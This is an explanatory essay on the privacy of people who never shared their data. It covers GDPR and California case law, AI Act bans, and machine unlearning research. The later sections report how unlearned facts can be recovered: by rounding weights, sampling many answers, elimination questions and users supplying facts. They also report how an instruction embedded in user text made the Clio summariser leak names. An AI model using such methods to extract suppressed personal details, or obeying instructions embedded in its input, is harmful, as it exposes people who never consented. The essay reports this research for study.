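A tax could make data buyers pay for the harm to third parties. In the example of Sam and Priya, each sale costs the other person about 50 cents. A 50-cent tax on each sale would stop both, because the company would have to spend $1.40 per person on data worth $1.00. But the same tax would also stop sales by two people who valued their privacy at only 90 cents each. It would raise the cost of each person's data from 58 cents to $1.08, even though the data is worth more to the company than privacy is to them. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a different tax for each person could solve this, but the tax authority would need an enormous amount of information about everyone's privacy.

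Nobody pays Ruth for her posts, so a tax on sales would not apply to them, and a tax on posting would charge her for asking for help. Bergemann and colleagues mention taxing the use of data instead, such as in targeted advertising, but note that this would reduce useful and harmful uses alike. A $50 tax also wouldn't deter an insurer that could save $2,000 by identifying Nora's risk.

Bergemann and colleagues also mention unions that would bargain for consumers as a group. A union for Sam and Priya would ask for at least $2.80, and the company would pay at most $2.00, so there would be no sale. But Nora has nothing to sell and might not be a member. Viljoen makes a similar criticism of data trusts, which manage data on behalf of the people who supplied it. The trusts often leave out the people the data will be used on.

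Acemoglu and colleagues propose a trusted intermediary that removes whatever one person's data reveals about people who don't want to share. If Sam sells his data and Priya doesn't, the intermediary subtracts 0.6 times Priya's value from Sam's and passes only the difference to the company. That difference has no correlation with Priya's trait. The company also learns less about Sam, because it can't be given his exact value without being able to estimate hers. The larger problem for non-sharers is that the intermediary needs Priya's data to do the subtraction, so she would have to hand over her own information to stop other people's data from revealing things about her.

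A public body could set rules for a whole category of data rather than approve each of Ruth's posts. For instance, it could let medical researchers use posts about family illness but forbid insurers from using them. Nora would have a say as a citizen even though she supplied no data, and researchers would not need every relative's agreement. Viljoen notes that during the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities wanted 60% of people to use contact-tracing apps, although lower uptake still helped. A public body could decide whether the benefit of wider use justified making the apps compulsory.

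However, governments commit some of the abuses that worry Viljoen most. US immigration authorities bought phone location data from a company called Venntel and used it to find and arrest people they suspected of being in the country illegally. The people they were looking for had no vote in electing the government responsible.

Even people who can vote may be too few to protect themselves. Suppose 200 people in a population of 100,000 come from families with a hereditary disease. If insurers could use relatives' posts to set prices, those 200 would each pay $2,000 more a year and everyone else would each save $5. A proposal to allow this would easily win a vote. It would also pass a simple cost-benefit test, because the majority would save $499,000 in total and the minority would lose $400,000. Viljoen recognises that some minority interests need special concern, but leaves it to democratic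 institutions to decide how to provide it. Nora would need a right against such pricing that the other 99,800 people could not easily vote away.

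## What the law offers a person who never shared data

Nora Ellery can use her existing legal rights on her own. If she lives in the European Union, most of them come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 to companies and public bodies that use information about people there. These rights don't depend on who supplied the information, so on paper someone who never shared data has as many as a customer. But using them is harder, because most begin with a request, and Nora has to know whom to ask and show which data are about her.

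### Whether the estimate is about her

The GDPR covers personal data, which is any information relating to a living person who has been or could be identified. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about a trainee accountant's exam script, the EU's highest court held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. Opinions and assessments count too. An insurer's note that Nora has a one-in-two chance of having her mother's disease is clearly personal data, because it describes her health and the insurer wrote it to set her premium.

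The reasoning behind the note is less clearly her personal data. In *YS* (2014), the same court held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not the applicant's personal data, although the facts in it were.

A pattern found across thousands of payroll officers becomes information about Nora only when someone applies it to her. The GDPR therefore gives her a say in how a company applies the pattern to her, but not in whether it learns the pattern from other people.

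### Sensitive facts that nobody has stated

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data revealing health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other traits, unless an exception applies. Neither Ruth's posts nor the staff list mentions Nora's health. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar problem in August 2022, in case C-184/20. A Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. A reader can often work out a person's sexual orientation from that name. The court held that data from which someone can deduce a sensitive trait get the same protection as data that state it.

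In such a case, the official filled in the form, so the partner did not share the data. The court objected that the law exposed relatives who held no public office, and suggested publishing "spouse" or "partner" without the name.

Two later rulings apply the principle to situations closer to Nora's. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether it concerns a user of the network or someone else. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that an online order for pharmacy medicines is health data even though it is only probable that the customer will be the one taking them. The GDPR's preamble also lists "disease risk" as health data, so the insurer can't avoid Article 9 by arguing that its estimate is only 50%.

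One of the exceptions covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". Ruth can make her own health data public in this sense but not her sister Nora's, so the insurer could more easily justify using the posts against Ruth than against Nora. To use them against Nora, the insurer would probably need her explicit consent or a specific law that allowed it.

The principle may cover too much if it is applied literally to language models. Dasanaike's tests showed that a model can infer ethnicity or religious sect from a name, so every list of names would be sensitive. The court avoided a similar result for search engines in 2019 by holding that the prohibition binds the operator only within its responsibilities, which in practice means after someone asks it to remove a link. Whether AI developers can rely on the same reasoning is unsettled. If they can, Nora would have to find the problem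 before a developer had to fix it.

A December 2025 ruling, *Russmedia*, points the other way. Someone had posted a false advert offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The court held that the online marketplace had to identify adverts containing sensitive data before publishing them, and check that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's explicit consent. If the same duty applied to Ruth's support forum, the forum would need consent from Ruth's mother, and perhaps from Nora, to publish Ruth's posts. That would protect Nora but bring back the problems of joint consent, including the violent father who could silence his daughter.

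### Identifiable to whom

Suppose the forum sells its posts to a research firm with codes in place of usernames. The forum can still link each code to an account, but the firm cannot. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered data of this kind in *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025). An EU agency that deals with failing banks had collected comments from a Spanish bank's former shareholders and creditors and passed some of the comments, in coded form, to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that whether coded data are personal data for a particular holder depends on whether that holder could realistically identify the people. *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, a 2026 case note in the Global Privacy Law Review, calls this the "relative" approach. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data the same way as the GDPR.

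Under this relative approach, Ruth's coded posts might be anonymous to the research firm but personal data to an insurer that also has the dental supplier's staff list. Lermen and colleagues could identify forum users with language models for a few dollars each, which showed that many holders of supposedly anonymous text could now find out who wrote it. The approach should therefore cover more text as identification gets cheaper, provided that courts take account of what the models can do.

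The court also held that the agency had to tell commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments, even if Deloitte could not identify who had written them, because the duty depends on what the agency knew when it collected the data. This part of the ruling helps Ruth more than Nora, because it rests on the relationship between an organisation and the people who gave it information, and Nora gave no information to anyone.

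In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data in a package of reforms called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. In October 2026 the member states agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026). The European Parliament has not yet agreed its own position, so the existing definition remains the law. Its members tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, according to *Ranking* (2026), an analysis by the Austrian campaign group noyb. On 7 December, *Digital Omnibus*, a news item from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that a split in the largest party group had paused the talks.

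The member states also approved another clause in the package, on when companies may use personal data for AI without consent, which may matter more to people who never shared their data. noyb, a campaign group, warns in *AI* (2026) that the clause would make almost any such use lawful, including the use of data about people who have never been customers of an AI company. The text may still change, and White describes the same provisions as clarifications that come with a need for safeguards. But noyb correctly points out that the right to object mentioned in the clause already exists. That right is also of little use to someone who doesn't know that a company has her data.

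### Whether anyone has to tell her

Under Article 14 of the GDPR, an organisation that gets someone's personal data from another source must tell that person what kinds of data it holds, why, and where the data came from, normally within a month. In a 2024 case about Hungarian COVID-19 certificates, the EU court read the article as also covering data that an organisation generates itself, so producing the estimate in-house does not excuse the insurer. The insurer has Nora's address from her policy application, so it can write to her.

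Article 14 makes an exception where telling people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, as long as the organisation protects people's interests in other ways, such as by publishing a notice. A model developer may qualify, because a company that has collected trillions of words has no postal address for most of the people mentioned in them, and finding the addresses would mean gathering still more data about those people.

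The exception has limits. In 2019 Poland's data protection authority fined the company Bisnode about €220,000 for not telling some six million people that it had taken their details from public business registers. Bisnode had argued that posting letters would cost too much. A Warsaw court later overturned part of the decision. But Bisnode sold information about identified people, whereas a language model developer can argue more convincingly that it doesn't know who is in its data.

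A notice on a developer's website will not reach Nora, who has no reason to visit it. In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT, partly for failing to inform people, and ordered a six-month public awareness campaign on radio and television, in print and online. A radio announcement can reach someone with no accounts. The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court had not yet published its reasons, so it was unclear whether it rejected the findings or only the penalty.

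### Finding Nora in the training data

If Nora hears about the model anyway, Article 15 allows her to ask its developer for a copy of her data. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a case in which someone in the Netherlands asked OpenAI in June 2023 for everything about them that it had used for training. The commission, Ireland's data protection authority, leads the EU's oversight of OpenAI because the company's European office is in Dublin.

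OpenAI replied that its training data, unlike a search engine, has no index by person. It could search for a specific verified identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find every mention of the person. It searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing. When the complainant also objected to the use of their data for training, OpenAI promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. The complainant did not reply to the commission's last letter, so the commission closed the case as settled in May 2025, nearly two years after the request, without a ruling on whether OpenAI's answer was good enough.

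Nora would probably get less. She has no account whose content OpenAI could leave out. A search for her name would turn up other Nora Ellerys and miss every post in which Ruth wrote "my sister". To help the developer find posts about her, she would have to supply her town, her job and Ruth's name, which may be more than it ever knew about her. Under Article 11, an organisation that can't identify someone in its data need not gather extra information just to answer a request, but the person may volunteer it. Even a perfect filter for Nora's name would leave in the posts about her mother, which the inference depends on.

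Nora would do better to write to the insurer, which keeps a file under her name. It must give her the estimate and any available information about its source. If a computer made the decision, the insurer must also explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, as the EU court held in 2025 in a case about the credit scorer Dun & Bradstreet. The insurer can't avoid this duty just by buying the estimate from someone else. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But Nora's right to a copy must not harm the rights of others. Because the file may also contain her mother's diagnosis and Ruth's posts, the insurer may have to withhold the passages that would show her how it reached its conclusion.

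Once Nora has seen the estimate, she can't use the right to correction, because one in two is correct. She could use it if the insurer had confused her with someone with the same name who has epilepsy. The right to erasure is more useful, since she can argue that no valid exception allowed the insurer to use health data. She can also object to the use, and the insurer would then have to stop unless it showed compelling reasons. Her case against the forum is weaker, because the right to erasure doesn't apply where publication is necessary for freedom of expression, and Ruth is writing about her own life.

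### Whether the model itself holds personal data

Regulators disagree about whether a model's weights, which are numbers, can contain personal data. In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model does not store any. Training breaks text into fragments and records how they relate, and no single number is about Nora. On this view, she can exercise her rights over what a company types into the model and what comes out, but not over the model itself. A company could also lawfully use a model that someone else had trained unlawfully.

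The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different view five months later. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish authority had requested, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data from the model, and very unlikely that a query would produce such data, even by accident. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, a law firm's summary, stresses that authorities have to decide this case by case.

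The Board's test fits the evidence better. In the *Hubble* experiments, a model could supply details from biographies it had seen often enough, although no single number in the model contained them. Similarly, a compressed file of personal data contains no readable sentences, but it isn't anonymous if anyone can unpack it. Hamburg's argument is stronger for the many people mentioned only once or twice in the training data, because a model probably can't reproduce anything about them.

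However, the Board's test is about people whose data went into the model. Suppose a developer removed every mention of Nora, so that the model could no longer reproduce anything about her. The model might then pass the test for her, yet still infer her risk when a user named her mother and sister. Hamburg and the Board would agree that this answer is personal data. Their dispute affects whether Nora can demand changes to the weights, but not whether she has rights over the answer.

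Whether a model is anonymous affects what happens if its developer broke the law to train it. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, the European Data Protection Board accepts that a company can lawfully use such a model if it has become truly anonymous. If the model still contains personal data, authorities have to consider the circumstances, and they can impose fines or order the erasure of unlawfully used data. The Board's opinion guides national authorities but does not bind courts.

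### A complaint about a false murder conviction

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. He has never been accused of a crime. But he does have three sons, and he comes from Trondheim, the town in the story. The age gap between the two boys in the story was also close to a real one in his family. The group noyb argued that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, in a *Complaint* (2025) filed for him that March with Norway's data protection authority.

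The complaint does not explain how the true details got into the answer. The model may have memorised something Holmen or somebody else had published, or it may have guessed. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so getting the town right proves little on its own. The case tests what an ordinary person can do about a false statement he never supplied, but it isn't clear evidence about inference from other people's data.

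noyb asked the Norwegian authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model so that it would produce accurate results about Holmen. It also suggested a fine and a temporary limit on the use of his data. OpenAI had answered his own complaint with what noyb called a template. noyb acknowledged that a later version of ChatGPT, which searches the web, might be less likely to repeat the story.

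Jansen and Meyerdierks (2026), in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, ask whether every invented statement about a real person is personal data, a question that comes before accuracy. They think it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The answer about Holmen should easily qualify as personal data under that test, because it gave his full name and read like a news summary. The EU court had also already held in the Meta case that the protection of sensitive data does not depend on the information being true.

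noyb still listed the case as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing. The group had argued that Norway should handle it because OpenAI's Dublin office mainly sold products and did not control the model, but the Irish authority had taken it over by June 2025. An earlier noyb complaint, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, concerned inaccurate data and refused access. It also went to Ireland, from Austria, and was still open 19 months after filing.

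Regulators have sometimes achieved more without a formal decision. On 4 December 2026 the Irish Data Protection Commission published its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools*. Several technology companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could reach through users' accounts. Under pressure from the Commission, they promised not to, and the Commission warned that such training breaks the GDPR. The statement explicitly covers people who write to someone with an agent and have "no knowledge of the use of the agent". If Ruth connects one of these companies' agents to her email, Nora's messages to her should now stay out of the company's training data. But the promise covers only training, so the agent can still read the messages while it works for Ruth, and infer things from them.

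### If Nora lived in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act protects residents of the state whether or not they are customers of the business. It applies only to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data. Its definition of personal information expressly includes inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's characteristics, predispositions or behaviour, so Nora would not need a court case to establish that such inferences count. In an opinion of March 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that a business must show people the inferences it holds about them if they ask, even inferences drawn from public records or bought data. The business does not have to reveal trade secrets, such as the program that produced the inferences. Courts give weight to the attorney general's opinions but are not bound by them.

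Nora can therefore see the estimate and have it corrected if it is wrong. She can't make the business delete it, because the Act only lets people delete information that the business collected *from* them. A customer who filled in a health questionnaire can have the answers deleted, but Nora never gave the business anything. The limit fits the idea that people control what they hand over, but it excludes everyone whose information was only inferred.

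A second law, the Delete Act, closes part of this gap by covering data brokers, which sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Californians can send one deletion request to all registered brokers through a state website, and since August 2026 the brokers have had to act on these requests. The website needs details such as a name, date of birth and email address to find people in brokers' records, so Nora would have to identify herself here too. The law doesn't cover an insurer or model developer that doesn't sell her data.

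California has legislated on the question that divides Hamburg and the EDPB. AB 1008, in force since January 2025, provides that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that are capable of outputting it. A developer in California therefore can't simply answer that its model consists of numbers. But the new wording addresses only the form of the information, and the older limits still apply. Nora's right to delete covers only data collected from her, and the Act excludes much publicly available information, probably including the staff list. It is also unclear whether a model is "capable of outputting" Nora's risk if it has to infer it from facts in a user's question.

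California has no close equivalent of the duty to inform people when their data comes from someone else. If a business collects data about Nora from other sources and does not sell or share it, the business does not have to notify her of the collection. From January 2027, new rules will require businesses to give notice before they use automated systems for significant decisions, and usually to offer a way to opt out. Significant decisions include those about jobs, housing, loans, education and healthcare, but not insurance premiums.

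### Rules that need no request from Nora

Several bans in the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, protect people even if they never find out that anyone has used their data. One prohibits systems that use a person's biometric data, such as measurements of the face, to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. Another prohibits building face recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. This matters to people who never shared their own data because friends and strangers post many of those pictures. A third prohibits systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

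The first ban would stop a company from guessing Nora's religion from her face in a group photograph. It would not cover inferences from the ramp in front of her house, which is not biometric data, or from Ruth's posts. The ban's list of traits also omits health. The bans are therefore effective within a narrow area, and most of what a language model can infer lies outside it.

Regulators can also order a company to destroy a model. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete the Facebook data it had obtained and any algorithms derived from it. The order covered data about millions of people who had never installed the app that collected it but whose Facebook friends had, and none of them had to request the deletion. But by then the company was bankrupt and had already used the data. In 2021 the commission ordered Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete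 face recognition models it had developed from users' pictures, which also showed people who were not users.

Such an order gives companies a strong reason to check where their data came from, because they could lose the model as well as pay a fine. But it applies only if they obtained the data illegally. Ruth published her posts willingly, and if a developer collected them lawfully, Nora's objection to the inference would not be grounds for destroying the model. Destroying a large model to protect one family's secret would also be a great loss to its users. Whether a developer could remove only the family's data is a technical question.

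### Judging the inference or restricting its use

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argue that European law focuses too much on the data that go into a decision and too little on the conclusions drawn from them. They propose a new right covering high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and whether the data and method are accurate and reliable. The person could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards. Neither the EU nor California has adopted such a right.

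The insurer would pass part of this test but might fail the rest. Its method is as reliable as the laws of inheritance, and the risk is relevant to the cost of insuring Nora. But it would also have to explain why posts from a support forum are an acceptable basis for pricing her policy. The GDPR lets the insurer avoid that question if it can find a legal exception. Under the proposal, it would have to justify using the posts before it used the estimate, so a regulator could check the justification even if Nora never learned of the estimate. She could also challenge the estimate afterwards, but only if she found out about it.

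Wachter and Mittelstadt's test requires someone to decide what is acceptable, and reasonable people disagree about hereditary risk. An insurer may think it unfair to charge low-risk customers for other people's illnesses. The test works better against poorly supported inferences, such as a guess about Nora's religion from three friends who turn out to be brothers. The insurer or employer could not show that its method was reliable, so nobody would need to settle a moral question.

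A legislature can instead decide the moral question itself and prohibit a particular use of information. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums, and employers from using it to make decisions about staff. Under the Act, genetic information includes diseases in a person's relatives. Ruth's post about their mother therefore contains genetic information about Nora, and an American health insurer may not use it to raise Nora's premium, whether the insurer got the post from Ruth, a data broker or a chatbot. The Act's regulations forbid an employer to search public sources for a family illness, but not to read about one there by chance. This is close to the distinction between the nurse, who can't help realising that Nora is at risk, and the insurer that set out to discover it.

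The Act also shows that a majority will sometimes protect people like the 200 in the town vote example. It passed the Senate unanimously and the House of Representatives with one vote against. Perhaps this was easier because almost anybody might turn out to have a disease in the family. However, the Act does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurers, or employers with fewer than 15 staff.

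European discrimination law can protect people even when an inference about them is wrong. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company in Bulgaria had put meters about six metres above the ground throughout a mainly Roma district, too high for residents to read. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained. The EU court held that the ban on ethnic discrimination also protects people who are harmed alongside the ethnic group being discriminated against. She didn't have to show that the company held any data about her.

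A ban enforced by a regulator can help many more people than individual rights do. Suppose insurers overcharge 1,000 people because of their relatives' posts. If one in five finds out, half of those complain and half of the complaints succeed, individual rights help 50 people. If the law bans such pricing and a regulator catches the insurers responsible for 30% of the cases, the ban helps 300 people, most of whom never knew they were overcharged. These numbers are invented, but one investigation can cover all of an insurer's customers, while individual rights only help those who find out, complain and win.

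The regulator still has to detect violations. A model might raise Nora's premium because of her surname and town without using any field labelled "family illness", and the insurer itself might not know why. An audit could reveal this, but only by using the family health data that Nora wants to keep private. Individual complaints can give an auditor a reason to investigate, as the shopkeeper's did in Bulgaria.

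A limit on how insurers or employers use an inference also does not stop a curious neighbour from asking a chatbot whether Nora is ill. The GDPR does not cover purely private activity, so Nora would have little claim against the neighbour. She would have to ask the company that runs the chatbot to change the model or stop it from answering.

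## Removing a person from the data or the model

If the chatbot company agreed to act on Nora's request, it might first try to remove her from its model through unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. Much of the early research on unlearning was a response to the right to erasure, so it deals with customers who want to withdraw their own records, but Nora has none to withdraw.

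### Exact unlearning

The strictest standard is exact unlearning, which Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) define informally in *UnUnlearning*. Let *D* be the training data, *F* the part to forget, *A* the training procedure and *U* the unlearning procedure. *U* is exact if, for every set *S* of possible models,

Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) ∈ *S*] = Pr[*A*(*D* without *F*) ∈ *S*]

The definition compares probabilities because training is partly random, for example in the order of the texts, so two runs on the same data produce different models. If the two sides are equal, nobody can tell from the finished model whether the developer removed *F* after training or never had it.

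The surest method is to delete *F* and train a new model from scratch, which is often too expensive for a large model. A developer who plans ahead can reduce the cost by training ten separate models, each on a tenth of the data, and combining their answers. To remove Ruth's posts, the developer then retrains only the models that trained on them. But in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), Bogen, Cooper and colleagues point out that developers can't add this design to a model they have already trained, and that it is still very costly for large language models.

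The developer also has to decide what belongs in *F*. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a company that is asked to delete someone's pictures should delete family photos with other people in them, or photos where the person is only in the background. Nora's case is harder, because a search for her face or name would miss the neighbour's picture of her front door and Ruth's posts about "my sister". Deleting those posts would also remove Ruth's account of her own life.

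### When there is nothing to remove

If Nora supplied no data and nothing in the training data refers to her, *F* is empty. Retraining without *F* is the same as retraining on all the data, so the original model already meets the definition of exact unlearning. It can still guess things about her from data about people like her.

Removing some of those people makes little difference. Suppose the training data describe 1,000 payroll officers of Nora's age in her town, and 800 of them have a trait that only 30% of all adults have. If the developer deletes the data of one of the 800, the proportion falls from 80% to 79.98%. To lower it to 30%, the developer would have to delete the data of more than 700 of them, and the model would then learn something false about payroll officers.

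Deletion does more to limit the inference about the disease, because that inference depends on information about one family. Without Ruth's posts and every copy of them, the model might have no record of the mother's diagnosis, and its estimate of Nora's risk would fall from one in two to almost zero. But a user could raise the estimate again by typing in the mother's symptoms. The model could still use what it learned from other families' posts and medical texts to match the symptoms to the disease and work out the risk to a child.

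Bogen and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a developer retrains a model without one person's data, a user supplies a few public details about that person, and the model infers their health from what it learned about similar people. The example shows that even perfect deletion can't rule out such a guess, but not how often the guess would be right. Deletion may be enough for someone who objects to a company using their data without consent, but it may not prevent what Nora objects to, which is what an insurer can learn about her from the model.

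### Changing a finished model

Approximate methods adjust the weights of an existing model instead of retraining it. Some come with a proof that the result resembles a retrained model, but most of those used on language models have no such proof and only make the unwanted answer less likely.

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss on text, while gradient ascent raises the loss on the text to be forgotten. The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the text. If the probability of a correct answer falls from 90% to 1%, the loss rises from 0.1 to 4.6. The loss has no upper limit, so a developer who continues for too long can severely damage the model's other abilities.

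Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the text as an example of what not to produce. It minimises

(2/β) ln[1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^β]

where *p*₀ is the probability before unlearning and β controls how far the model may drift. As *p* approaches zero, so does this quantity, and the pressure to change the model fades. Other methods train the model towards a replacement answer, such as "I'm not sure".

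Representation misdirection changes the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text, disturbing them for the unwanted subject and keeping them close to the original for everything else. The task vector method trains a copy of the model intensively on the facts to be forgotten, to find which way the weights move. It then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

*Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) gives examples of what such models produce. The researchers asked a small model about the parents of Hina Ameen, an invented author whose father is an estate agent and whose mother is a doctor. After training with a method based on gradient ascent, the model produced stray characters. After training towards another answer, it replied that it wasn't sure. After training with a variant of NPO, it said the father was a doctor and the mother a locksmith. One example per method isn't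 enough to rank them, but the examples show that forgetting can take very different forms. If the Ameens were real, the false jobs would replace a privacy problem with an accuracy problem like Arve Hjalmar Holmen's.

Researchers usually test unlearning by asking questions before and after. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), Qian, Zhang and colleagues use a score called forget quality:

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after / accuracy before)

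If a model answered 80% of questions correctly before unlearning and 20% after, its forget quality is 75%. A perfect score isn't always desirable. Suppose half the people in a town have some trait, and the model has to say whether each person has it. To score 100%, it would have to be wrong about everyone, and anyone who noticed could get the correct answers by reversing its own. Accuracy should fall to what a model that never had the data would achieve by guessing.

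### Facts that follow from other facts

Even when a model no longer produces a fact, it may still produce others that imply it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. If a model stops producing this fact but still gives Xavier Ross as both Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, a user can deduce that Wyatt is her child. Deep unlearning requires the developer to remove enough facts that nobody can deduce the target fact from those that remain.

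Suppose a model has learned five facts about Nora's family, and call her mother Jean:

- Jean is Nora's mother.
- Jean is Ruth's mother.
- Nora is Ruth's full sister.
- Jean has the disease.
- Nora has a one-in-two chance of having inherited it.

The developer wants to remove the last of these. Wu and colleagues look for minimal sets of facts, whose removal is just enough to block every deduction. Recall is the share of a minimal set that a method has removed, calculated for whichever set gives the highest score.

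| Facts removed | Recall | Can a user still deduce Nora's risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Nora's risk | 50% | Yes, because her mother has the disease |
| Nora's risk; Jean is Nora's mother | 67% | Yes, because Jean is her sister's mother |
| Nora's risk; Jean is Nora's mother; Nora is Ruth's sister | 100% | No |
| Nora's risk; Jean has the disease | 100% | No |

Removing Jean's diagnosis would change fewer facts, but it would erase something Ruth chose to write about. Removing Nora from the family would leave Ruth's story largely intact. The developer could also remove the rule of inheritance, but that would make the model less helpful to every patient who asks about it.

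Every fact in a minimal set must be removed, so any recall below 100% means that a user can still deduce the target. Wu and colleagues set a more lenient goal of 80% recall while keeping 80% of the other facts. They invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details, trained four models on them, and tried to remove 55 of the relationships one at a time. None of the four unlearning methods reached the goal on average. The best result was gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, which kept 77% of the other facts when recall was at least 80%, losing roughly 160 facts to hide one. The models lost more of the family relationships than of the biographical details, so most of the damage would be to facts about the relatives of the person who wants to be forgotten.

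These experiments used older models, and the larger ones did better. The facts were also simpler than they would be in real life, where Camila might be Wyatt's stepmother. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) proposes a test for less certain connections. The test searches the model for facts correlated with the one the model was meant to forget, then uses a second model to judge whether those facts still reveal it.

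Qian and colleagues used indirect questions to test six unlearning methods on three models, with facts about the real world and the Harry Potter books. On Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent had a forget quality of 72% for direct questions but 33% for questions that the model could answer by elimination. The same reasoning would expose Nora if five colleagues denied reporting their firm. Representation misdirection showed the opposite pattern on that model, with 22% for direct questions and 81% for elimination. Developers therefore can't assume that one kind of question is always the hardest test, and direct questions alone can give a badly misleading score.

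Forgotten facts can also return by accident. Developers often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run. If unlearning has moved a weight from 0.512 to 0.508, rounding to one decimal place turns both into 0.5 and cancels the change. Qian and colleagues found that existing unlearning methods were vulnerable to this recovery, and to attacks that sample many answers or repeat key words in the question.

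Users can also supply the missing facts, which Shumailov and colleagues call "ununlearning". In their example, a developer removes the concept of a tiger from a model. The model still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", and it needs the last two to describe zebras. A user who describes a tiger as a big, striped cat can then get the model to reason about tigers again. Their paper is about dangerous knowledge, such as how to make weapons, and explicitly excludes privacy, but the argument also applies to Nora. If the developer has removed her from the model's information about her family, a user can restore the link by typing that she is Ruth's sister. An insurer may already have that fact on file.

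### Taking names out before training

A developer could instead use a filter to remove names before training. If the staff list did not include Nora's name, the model would have more trouble connecting her with her job and town. However, the filter can only remove names it detects.

In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025), Pham, Kairouz and colleagues tested 12 language models on more than 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of something else, such as a place, company or mineral. One was Adomite, from the mineral name adamite. They put the names into two-sentence texts that could describe either a person or a thing. The best model found 82% of these names on average, compared with 99.6% of common American first names. GPT-5 found only 12% of the names that resembled mineral names.

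The test was deliberately hard. Human volunteers recognised only 66% of a selection of names that the models often missed. The test measured how well software recognises names in short texts, not how well any company cleans its training data. A filter for trillions of words might have to use less computing power per word, but it would usually have more context for each name.

An imperfect filter can still help, because a model is less likely to memorise details that appear less often. If a name appears 16 times and the filter has an 82% chance of finding each mention, about three mentions remain on average. But this assumes that misses are spread evenly. If the filter mistakes the surname for a mineral every time, all 16 mentions stay in, so people with unusual names may get much less protection than average.

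Ordinary instructions in a text can make the problem worse. Pham and colleagues tested Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising conversations without personal details, on invented conversations. When the user's text included a request to keep the name intact, the share of summaries that revealed an unusual name rose from 4% to 18%, because the model applied an instruction meant for someone else. Even a perfect name filter would leave in Ruth's description of a sister who works in payroll.

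### Rewriting text before a model reads it

Ruth could reduce what a model can infer by editing her posts before publishing them. In *Beyond PII* (2025), Wang, Taft and colleagues asked 240 American adults to rewrite invented online comments. Each participant learned which fact a model could infer, such as the writer's age or occupation, and tried to hide it. The researchers then checked whether a model could still infer the fact.

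| Who or what rewrote the comment | Inference blocked |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% |
| Participants | 28% |
| Rescriber, replacing personal details with placeholders | 24% |
| Rescriber, making personal details more general | 12% |

Rescriber, a tool for removing explicit personal details, found such details in only 78% of the comments, and its scores cover only those comments. Its low scores show that hiding names and similar details is a different task from hiding what a text implies.

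Participants mostly paraphrased, which often left the clue in place. One comment revealed that its writer had an MBA. Changing "MBA" to "my degree" hid this, but removing a different word from the sentence didn't. In a sample of 124 rewrites, 37% of those that used paraphrasing worked, compared with 67% of those that made a detail more general and 71% of those that added ambiguity. Wang and colleagues tried to include equal numbers of successful and failed rewrites, so these figures help compare strategies but exaggerate how often each succeeds.

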